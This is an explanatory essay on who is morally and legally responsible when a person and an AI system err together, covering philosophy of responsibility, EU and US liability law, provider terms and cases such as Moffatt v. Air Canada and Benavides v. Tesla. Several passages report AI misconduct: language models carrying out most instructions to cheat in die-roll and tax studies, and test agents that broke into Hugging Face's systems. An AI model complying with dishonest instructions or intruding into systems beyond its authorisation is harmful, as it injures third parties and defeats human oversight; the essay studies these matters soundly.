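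In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that safety has to come from designing the person and the AI system as one cognitive unit, in which each regulates the other. They want AI safety research to stop treating the system as an outside agent that people must constrain. Their main reason is that AI now influences what people notice and which options they consider before they start to deliberate. A supervisor who judges a problem from facts the system selected isn't really outside the system. They recommend that systems show sources where possible, communicate uncertainty, make comparison easy and prompt people to verify when the stakes are high.

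Some of the evidence on advice supports them. When the ten British breast-screening readers worked with the AI system, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than when they worked alone. A test of the system alone would have counted its misses but not the cancers that the readers stopped seeing, so errors like these are best studied by testing the reader and the system together.

External constraints may still be the right remedy even when a person and a machine form a joint system. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, and it didn't depend on any shared understanding with them. The adaptive stimulator is at least as closely joined to its user as any chat assistant, yet it operates within limits that a clinician sets. Two pilots also form a joint system, and airlines still require them to follow rules.

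The coupling this proposal describes is also hard to measure. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest *mutual information* between human and AI decisions as one index, which measures how much knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose an assistant recommends "pay" for half of the invoices and "hold" for the rest. A clerk who copies every recommendation shares 1 bit of information with the assistant per invoice, and so does a clerk who always does the opposite. A clerk who decides independently shares 0 bits. The index measures how tightly the decisions are linked, but not whether the link is healthy. Their other suggested index, how far a person's conclusions diverge from the system's, would distinguish the first two clerks but would not show whether either was using good judgement.

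Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that claims based mainly on chat systems may not apply to agents that work over long periods. The second limitation is awkward because they also cite agents as the reason that older ideas of supervisory control no longer work. Their argument is a good reason to look for errors in the human-AI pair as well as in the machine, but it does little to justify relaxing an agent's permissions.

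### A simulated implant

Researchers can't yet connect an AI system to healthy people's brains and observe how their thinking changes, because the technology is immature and the ethical obstacles are serious. A team at the MIT Media Lab simulated the connection instead. In *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a large language model stands in for the human brain, and a second program, which the team calls an "AI-Symbiont", reads and alters the model's internal activity. The program compares this activity under contrasting conditions to find a pattern associated with a particular kind of processing. It then strengthens or weakens that pattern while the model runs, a technique called *activation steering*.

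Steering that suited the task could improve the model's performance, but steering that didn't suit it reduced performance by a larger amount. The team suggests that the risks of badly aimed brain stimulation may greatly exceed the benefits of well-aimed stimulation.

The simulation shows that this imbalance can occur in an artificial network, and it lets designers test failures without hurting anyone. However, it is poor evidence of how large the risk is to people. Training has already tuned a language model to perform well, so many arbitrary changes will harm it. A model that gets 90 per cent of answers right can gain at most 10 percentage points but lose 90. A patient with severe depression starts from a much worse position and may have more to gain. Unlike a patient, the model also has no body, no clinician and no way to ask someone to switch the device off.

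### Boundaries drawn by rule

The law can protect people without first deciding where the mind ends. Article 3 of the European Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for mental integrity but, as Tesink and colleagues note, doesn't define it. They discuss Patient R, whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. After several years, the manufacturer had financial difficulties and forced her to give the device up, and she suffered emotional harm for years. If the mind is confined to the brain, the removal may have violated her mental integrity because of the distress it caused. If the device had become part of her mind, removing it interfered with her mind regardless of how she felt afterwards.

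Protection of this kind can make errors harder to correct. If an assistant's memory is part of the clerk's mind, her employer might need her consent to delete the account number that a fraudster planted there.

Recent rules on neural data are based on where the information comes from. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It advises governments to require explicit consent and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity. Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator, then sued the American company Emotiv over a headset that recorded his brain activity through the scalp. Emotiv stored the recordings, and he couldn't export them without a paid licence. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court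 ordered the company to delete them, without having to decide whether a recording is part of a mind.

An assistant's stored memory of a person may reveal as much as a neural recording, but rules on neural data generally don't cover it. California added neural data to its privacy law in 2024 and excluded anything a company infers from non-neural information. Signs of depression that a headset detects therefore count as neural data, but the same signs inferred by an assistant from six months of late-night messages don't, although rules on health information may apply.

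General privacy law fills part of the gap. In the European Union, people can obtain the personal data that a company holds about them, correct it and often have it deleted, whether the data came from a brain or a conversation. But deletion can be delayed. For several months in 2025, a US court order required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence.

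Girardi wanted deletion, but Patient R wanted to keep what she had. EU law lets people move data they have provided from one service to another, but that right doesn't clearly cover what an assistant has inferred about them, and it doesn't oblige a provider to keep the assistant running. These rights also cover only information about the person herself, and the supplier's account number, which the fraudster would most want to change, is probably not the clerk's personal data.

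## Who is morally responsible for a joint error

When a clerk and an AI system together send €40,000 to the wrong account, the bank may be able to tell from its records whose login made the payment, but not who deserves blame. Moral responsibility usually requires control and knowledge. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of the control condition in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*.

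Fischer and Ravizza give an example that involves shared control. Sally, a learner driver, steers right in a car with two sets of controls. Her instructor also wants to go right and does nothing, but would have taken over if she had tried to go any other way. Sally couldn't have made the car go elsewhere, yet she guided it herself. Fischer and Ravizza call this *guidance control* and argue that responsibility requires this kind of control. The action has to come from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons, meaning that the person would recognise good reasons to act differently and would act on at least some of them.

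A clerk who approves invoices by habit can pass this test. If a red warning would have made her stop, her habit responds to reasons, and she can be responsible for approving an invoice even if the system would have paid it anyway. The clerk with the brain-computer interface fails the test because she tried to move the cursor to "hold", but the system pushed it to "pay" based on its estimate of her goal, as if the instructor had seized the wheel.

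Responsibility can also rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons when he hits someone, but he was able to when he started drinking. Likewise, if an AI agent pays invoices while the clerk sleeps, the choice that matters was made earlier, by whoever gave the agent permission. The knowledge condition then concerns what that person could have foreseen when giving it.

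### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. A manufacturer is normally responsible for a machine's defects and an operator for how he uses it, because each can predict what the machine will do. But a machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows. Its programmers did not write those rules and its operator may have no way to read them, so Matthias thought it unfair to hold either responsible for the machine's actions. He called this a *responsibility gap*, and thought society would have to give up such machines or face harms for which no person is responsible.

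The altered invoice is a poor test of his argument, because the fraudster is to blame in every version. Suppose instead that there is no fraudster, and the AI system confuses two suppliers with similar names.

If the system only advised, there is normally no responsibility gap, because the clerk entered the transfer herself and could have compared the names. With an approval gate, the answer depends on what the request showed. If it displayed the invoice beside the payee, she could have compared the names much as before, but if it displayed only an amount, she could refuse but had no reason to. An agent that acts alone comes closest to Matthias's case, since the clerk was asleep and neither her manager nor the provider could have predicted this particular confusion. A decoder that turns "hold" into "pay" is similar, because it learned from the clerk's own signals, no engineer set the values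 that failed, and she was trying to hold the payment.

A common reply is that people can be to blame for an error without having predicted that particular error. The manager knew that agents sometimes confuse names, and the implant's maker knew roughly how often its decoder misreads a command, so both chose to run a risk. On this view, they are to blame if the risk was unreasonable, for example because the agent could pay any amount to anyone. If they took sensible precautions and were unlucky, no one is to blame, and the error could be called an accident, like storm damage. But people who would have blamed a careless clerk for the same payment may feel that somebody should answer for it.

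### Meaningful human control

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to prevent the gap by design. They extended Fischer and Ravizza's account to people and machines together. On their view, a system is under *meaningful human control* if it meets two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. *Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

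| Coupling | How tracking can fail | How tracing can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The clerk copies every recommendation, and the program doesn't compare suppliers' names | Neither she nor whoever chose the program knows how often it is wrong |
| Approval | She approves whatever appears, so a good reason to refuse changes nothing | The request doesn't show her what she is approving, and her manager assumes that she checks |
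| Delegation | The agent obeys a spending limit but ignores the purpose of the payment | The person who set its permissions doesn't understand what it can do with them |
| Implant | The decoder, or a copilot that expects "pay", moves the cursor against her reason to hold | The engineers know the decoder but not the invoice, and she knows the invoice but not the decoder |

Neither condition requires a person in the loop. An agent may make payments unattended all night but stop whenever a payee doesn't match the company's records. It then responds to a reason the company cares about, and a manager who understands its limits can answer for it. A clerk who approves 200 payments without reading them helps meet neither condition, even though every payment needs her approval. The unattended agent can therefore be under more meaningful human control than the one that needs a clerk's approval.

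Deciding which reasons a system should track is harder. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, as described by Baum and colleagues, distinguish *proximal* reasons, which bear on a single action, from *distal* reasons, such as plans and values. Each manoeuvre a self-driving car makes may be justified, yet the car may still drive too fast for an owner who wanted above all to get home safely. A cursor copilot can fail in the opposite way, by serving the clerk's general aim of paying suppliers on time while overriding her reason to hold this invoice.

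People can also have bad reasons, and a system that helps its owner cheat tracks his reasons very well. Veluwenkamp therefore argues that a system has to track reasons that actually count in favour of an action, whether or not they motivate anyone. But such reasons may apply to everybody, so tracking them may not show who is responsible for the system. Baum and colleagues answer that roles attach reasons to particular people. For example, an accounts manager has a duty to protect suppliers' payments because of her job. They accept that this answer works only when somebody holds such a role. It applies more readily to a company than to a man at home who uses an implant to open a website.

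Meaningful human control is mainly a standard for building systems. Baum and colleagues say its purpose is to close a *control gap* by keeping risk at a morally acceptable level, not to find someone to blame afterwards.

### Kiener's abundance of responsible people

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener accepts that there may be nobody to blame for a harm but argues that someone is still responsible for it. He argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people instead of a gap in responsibility. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, apply this argument to AI agents.

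Kiener separates blame from *answerability*. A person is answerable if certain others can demand that she explain and justify what she did. The unpaid supplier has the standing to demand this, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent confused the names. The manager may reply that her decisions were right, or admit a fault and offer an excuse. She may also argue that the harm lay outside her role, or that her agent did not cause it. If none of these replies applies, she can still acknowledge the harm and apologise. She is open to blame only if she was at fault and has no excuse.

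Answerability is also *strict*, like offences that a person can commit without intention or negligence. A manager who set sensible limits, read the agent's records and revised the limits when necessary still has to answer to the supplier. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against one's conduct, and that nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the manager could not respond to the reasons against this particular payment, but had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against mistaken payments in general, which is one way of responding to the reasons against them.

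Several people can each be fully answerable for the same error, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. If the agent exceeded the limits the manager set, its provider must answer for the error too, but this does not reduce the manager's duty to answer.

Who is responsible depends on who could have taken precautions. A clerk who acts on advice could have compared the names, and her employer could have tested the program before buying it. A clerk at an approval gate may have had little opportunity to prevent the error if she didn't design the request and can't slow the queue, but her manager and the provider had plenty. With a delegated agent, whoever set its permissions had most of the opportunity. The implant is the hardest case. The user agreed to the device and could perhaps have asked for a confirmation step, but someone who can't otherwise communicate had no real alternative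 to accepting the risk. She might also have to explain herself through the decoder that made the error.

Critics could say that Kiener answers a different question from the one Matthias raised. Matthias worried that nobody could fairly bear the consequences of a harm, and Kiener identifies somebody who must explain it. A supplier who receives an honest explanation may still be €40,000 short, and Baum and colleagues agree that strict answerability doesn't settle who must compensate whom. They also set aside cases involving several agents and organisations, such as an invoice that passes from the clerk's agent to a payment firm's agent. An abundance of responsible people could help the supplier least in those cases, because each party can truthfully say that another also owes an answer.

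### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had little control simply because she was nearest to the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues in a 2019 paper that human operators can likewise take the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it.

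One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to open or close. Another instrument indicated that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

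The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the operators' actions were the main factor in making it serious, but it also found reasons for those actions, including poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but nobody had clearly warned the staff at Three Mile Island. Elish worries that "operator error" can become the whole explanation, although other people had shaped what the operators could know and do.

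According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the influence to do so. The operators had more influence than understanding. They could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve, which the staff did after more than two hours. A clerk would be in a similar position if her screen displayed "payee verified" when the program had checked only that the payee field wasn't empty.

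Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. It would be fair to blame the clerk if her screen had shown two different names and she had had time to read them. Elish's concept of the crumple zone is a reason for investigators to establish how much control and knowledge the nearest person had.

### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure how much a person really contributes to decisions that are formally hers. They measure causal responsibility, which is a person's influence on what happens, not whether she deserves blame. Their measure uses *entropy*, written H, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. If Z is the action that results, the person's share is

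Resp(Z) = H(Z | machine) / H(Z).

The share is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows what the machine measured, inferred and recommended, divided by the total uncertainty about the action. It is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them.

Suppose a system flags 10 per cent of invoices as suspicious. The clerk holds 95 per cent of the flagged invoices and 1 per cent of the others, so she holds 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.104 of all invoices. The total uncertainty is

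H(Z) = −0.104 log₂ 0.104 − 0.896 log₂ 0.896 ≈ 0.482 bits.

The remaining uncertainty about what she will do is 0.2864 bits for a flagged invoice and 0.0808 bits for an unflagged one. The average is 0.1 × 0.2864 + 0.9 × 0.0808 ≈ 0.101 bits. Her share is therefore 0.101 / 0.482 ≈ 0.21, although she makes the final decision on every invoice.

A careless clerk can have a high share. If she ignored the flags and tossed a coin, her decisions would be unrelated to the flags and she would score 1. So would a clerk who approved 97 per cent of payments at random. If she approved every payment, there would be no uncertainty about her decisions and the formula would divide zero by zero. But a clerk who examined every invoice and always agreed with an accurate system would score 0, even if she was ready to overrule it.

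Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets. By their calculations, an operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is to the difference between targets and other objects. The share is the same whether the system needs her authorisation or acts unless she aborts, if she has the same information in both cases. This result holds only because the calculation leaves out time. If she is late or distracted, the system that needs her authorisation waits, while the other fires.

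A later experiment shows why a larger human share can be worse. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports on 60 students who acted as factory inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with the help of a red or green signal from a classification system. For half of the students, the researchers made good and defective items hard to tell apart. When these students worked with an accurate system, the best strategy would have given them a share of 12 per cent. Their actual share was 46 per cent because they trusted their own weaker judgement, and they distinguished good items from defective ones less well than the system did by itself.

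An average over many decisions also can't settle whether one of them was careless. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive and the co-heads of its equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning, given how many warnings are false. They propose to compare the expected value U of what a person did with that of her best option, given what she knew at the time:

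reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best)).

The best option scores 1. Suppose paying a fraudulent invoice costs 40 units and holding a genuine one costs 1. If 2 per cent of fraud alerts are correct, the expected cost after an alert is 0.8 for paying and 0.98 for holding, so a clerk who pays scores 1. If 10 per cent are correct, the costs are 4 and 0.9, and paying scores e^(−3.1) ≈ 0.05. The outcome could be the same €40,000 loss in both cases, so an investigator needs the alert system's record to distinguish them. The score also depends on the units. If the analyst measured the same costs in units a tenth of the size, 0.05 would become practically zero, so somebody has to justify the choice.

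### Feeling responsible without having control

A person's own sense of responsibility can be as misleading as other people's blame. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, a simulated AI system disabled some actions, and participants left with only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those who had a choice. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and had understood less about it.

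Yet in the last emergency every action led to a crash, so nobody could have prevented it. People with several options felt more responsible than people with one, even though they had no more control over the outcome.

The ratings may partly reflect earlier crashes. Participants who had only one action available did better in the first nine emergencies because that action was the right one, so they had fewer mistakes to feel guilty about.

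Giving participants more than two actions made no clear difference to how responsible they felt or how well they decided. A company could therefore make its staff feel responsible just by adding a second button, even if it gave them no real control. For example, a clerk who can choose only between "approve" and "approve and notify" cannot stop the payment. *Don't blame me* warns designers against such pseudo-choices.

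Participants also held the AI system responsible, to about the same degree as its developer. The paper's summary reports that these judgements did not depend on the number of actions, but its detailed results show that judgements of the AI system differed between one action and six. Most philosophers think machines can't be morally responsible. An overseer who disagrees may assume that a recommendation already reflects moral considerations, and check it less carefully.

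### How instructions affect honesty

Delegation can also change what people are willing to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them the reported number in cents for each roll. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a machine to do it. A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate and gave very similar results to the first.

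| Who reported, and how the person gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The person reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine, following the person's rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data that the person chose | About 50% |
| A machine, with a dial the person set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The last figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had a 14 per cent chance of choosing it. The main results still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

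Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out the lie. Matthias's gap does not apply to such people, because they controlled the instruction, and a check with a separate group showed that people generally understood what each set of training data would make the machine do. Likewise, a manager who tells an agent to "cut costs whatever it takes" may not be able to predict which supplier it will cheat, but she could have foreseen that it might cheat one.

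Written instructions, the usual way to direct an AI agent, led to less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions, and about a quarter of these asked for some cheating. People did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, but the machines complied much more often. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human assistants carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. Adding an explicit ban on cheating to the end of the user's instruction reduced the models' compliance most. Newer models may behave differently.

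The die-roll studies involved tiny sums, and delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports better behavior in a game where group members must give up some of their own money to avoid a shared loss. But the difference in compliance between human assistants and AI agents affects who is responsible. If a manager tells a human assistant to cheat a supplier, the assistant can refuse, and shares the blame if he obeys. If she tells an AI agent to do it, there may be no other person who could have refused.

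## Who is legally liable for a joint error

A court can order compensation for a mistaken payment without settling who deserves blame. But it must decide whose act the payment was, which can depend on how the person and the system worked together. No single law covers joint errors, so lawyers draw on rules about data protection, products, contracts, hacking and medical devices. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules to address other problems.

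### Duties of oversight in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as refusing them a loan. The right has exceptions, for instance when a person has explicitly consented, but even then she can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

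Having a person sign the final decision may not be enough to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions, because of a December 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated the score the bank used. SCHUFA gave only general information and said that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

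A loan officer can therefore be in the loop while the decision that matters legally has already happened at another company.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

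In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux argue that a formal approver can satisfy the wording of Article 22 and still fail Article 14. Suppose a loan officer confirms each automated refusal within five seconds. A human took part in every decision, so none was "solely" automated. But she has too little time to notice an error, so nobody is overseeing the system effectively. A colleague who doesn't approve decisions, but has the time and authority to examine and reverse refusals, might meet Article 14. Baum and Laux conclude that this arrangement may protect applicants better than the one Article 22 appears to demand.

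The difference is probably smaller in practice than in the wording. Under guidance that European data-protection authorities issued in 2018, a token review is not enough, and the reviewer must be able to change the decision. But an applicant who sees only that a named officer confirmed the refusal can't tell how long the officer spent on it.

Some contracts impose a similar duty sooner. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's usage policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions about people since 12 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, the reviewer must have authority to change the model's recommendations. A bank that uses Claude to assess loans may therefore owe this duty to Anthropic a year before the AI Act imposes it. The loan applicant normally can't enforce the contract because they aren't a party to it.

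Neither EU rule is likely to help with the €40,000 invoice. Article 22 protects individuals, and the supplier is a company. The AI Act doesn't list invoice payment as a high-risk use, and its credit-scoring category excludes fraud detection.

### Compensation for defective software

A company that breaches the AI Act can be fined, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Apart from national law, victims therefore depend mainly on the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985.

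The directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

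Several of its provisions suit systems that change after sale. A court must consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether the product is defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by its own update or by its failure to supply a security update. If the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can make similar presumptions when a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect was likely. These presumptions could matter a great deal to someone with an implant, who can't read the decoder's settings or find out alone what an update changed.

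Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or loss of data outside their professional lives. They can't claim for a purely financial loss, and companies can't claim at all. A patient injured by her adaptive stimulator might have a good case under it, but the company that paid the fraudster does not.

The new rules apply to products that manufacturers place on the market after 9 December 2026, so implants fitted before then generally remain under the old ones. Member states must write the directive into national law by that date. If a country is late, an injured person usually can't sue a private manufacturer under the directive itself, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

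### Blaming the system in North America

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claiming the discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay. When he took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

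In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer, and awarded the customer C$812.02, including interest and fees. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

*Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts, though Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) predicts that American courts will agree with it. The ruling concerns a company's duty to a customer who relied on its system. If the accounts clerk follows bad advice from a program, *Moffatt* suggests that her company can't blame the program when the supplier complains. The ruling doesn't settle whether the company can then recover the money from the program's provider.

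Dickinson Wright also cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, which classifies a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, calling Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a program can commit its user to a contract that nobody has reviewed. An approval gate may prevent a bad purchase, but a company that removes it is probably still bound by what the program buys.

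Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The provider of an invoice agent could still use other defences, such as arguing that nobody could have foreseen the error, that something else caused the loss, or that the company using the agent gave it too much authority. The statute doesn't specify how to divide the loss among the parties.

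American hacking law poses a different problem because it generally requires someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code and AI models. A company can cause this kind of damage without any employee intending it or even knowing about it.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October in response to such incidents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both operators and developers of agents liable for hacking, in criminal as well as civil law. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives the conditions:

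- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

The attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either of them.

Recklessness usually means ignoring a risk that one is aware of, so it matters whether the law considers the agent's recklessness or the user's. In MeriTalk's summary of the bill, the agent is reckless. But in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". Courts have long experience of judging whether a person ignored a risk, but the wording in MeriTalk's summary might require them to decide whether software can do so.

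A mistaken invoice payment isn't hacking, so the bill would probably not cover it. The bill might apply if the agent couldn't find the supplier's bank details and broke into the supplier's computers to look for them. The bill's prospects are also uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position conflicts with much of his party and the White House, and in November the bill was still a proposal.

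Other proposals in the Senate are broader. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* announces the AI LEAD Act, which would let people harmed by AI products sue the companies behind them. The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a discussion draft, would require agents to meet a duty of loyalty to their users. That might stop a shopping agent from favouring sellers who pay its provider. It would do less about the fraudulent invoice, since a loyal agent can still accept a forged document.

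### What provider terms leave to the customer

Contracts already allocate much of the risk. The 13 November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, including payments. Users must also supply oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does.

That clause uses the word "responsible", while the clauses on connected apps and customised versions of ChatGPT use "solely responsible". A 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers also makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging their accuracy. This language fits advice well, because the clerk reads an output and then uses it. A payment that an agent made overnight is harder to describe as the company's use of an output. The newer clause on agents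 avoids that problem by covering actions directly.

OpenAI's business agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions that include gross negligence. Under this cap, a company that paid €300 a month could recover at most €3,600 of a €40,000 loss. It would first have to show that OpenAI was liable, and the agreement excludes most claims for indirect losses.

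National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes similar terms from Meta, due to take effect on 30 October 2026. They make business customers "solely responsible" for Meta's AI features and the content these produce. Separate terms require a business to *indemnify* Meta (cover its losses and legal costs) if the business's AI agent leads to a claim. If an airline's WhatsApp agent gave a customer the same wrong answer that Moffatt received, the airline might have to both compensate the customer and pay Meta's legal costs.

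Companies can change these terms quickly. OpenAI published terms for businesses that run their own agents in ChatGPT, then revised them days later, on 18 November, when reporters asked about a clause that seemed to waive unrelated legal claims. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, the new version limits the waiver to claims arising from a business's own agent. One lawyer thought a customer could still sue for money but could not get a court order to stop OpenAI from using certain data.

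Dickinson Wright says businesses are caught between a bill that would increase their liability and contracts that reduce their protection. That is fair, but a contract only allocates losses between the parties who agreed to it. The supplier never accepted OpenAI's terms, so they don't affect its claim for the €40,000. A provider also can't use its terms to transfer a prison sentence to a customer. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

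The duty to supervise may also be hard to fulfil. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told senators that agents often work too fast and on too large a scale for humans to supervise in detail. OpenAI's terms require only "appropriate" oversight. A court might have to decide whether that means reviewing every payment, reviewing a sample, or not giving the agent the job.

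### Dividing fault between a driver and Tesla

A jury can hold both the person and the system's maker responsible for a joint error, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

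Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he admitted he wasn't watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let Autopilot run on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to check that drivers were paying attention, and encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

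0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla has said it will appeal. Verdicts vary with the facts and the jury, and two California juries cleared Tesla in other Autopilot cases in 2023.

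The Miami jury's division of fault kept the driver from becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although he was plainly careless. The jury could divide fault this way because it was judging the design of the whole arrangement, including how the car monitored its driver. Lawyers in an invoice case could ask for the same approach if the approval screen hid the new account number, arguing that the clerk approved carelessly and that the provider designed the approval step poorly. However, *Benavides* involved a death and an injury, and courts are generally less willing to make a manufacturer pay strangers for a purely financial loss.

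Tesla said it couldn't find important data from the crash, but an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Someone who has to prove what an agent or a decoder did could similarly depend on its maker's records.

### Medical-device approval and lawsuits over implants

In the United States, approval of an implant by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can prevent a patient from suing its manufacturer. The most demanding route is *premarket approval*, in which the FDA examines evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. A less demanding route, 510(k) clearance, requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to the Supreme Court, the FDA spends an average of about 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval and 20 hours on one for 510(k) clearance.

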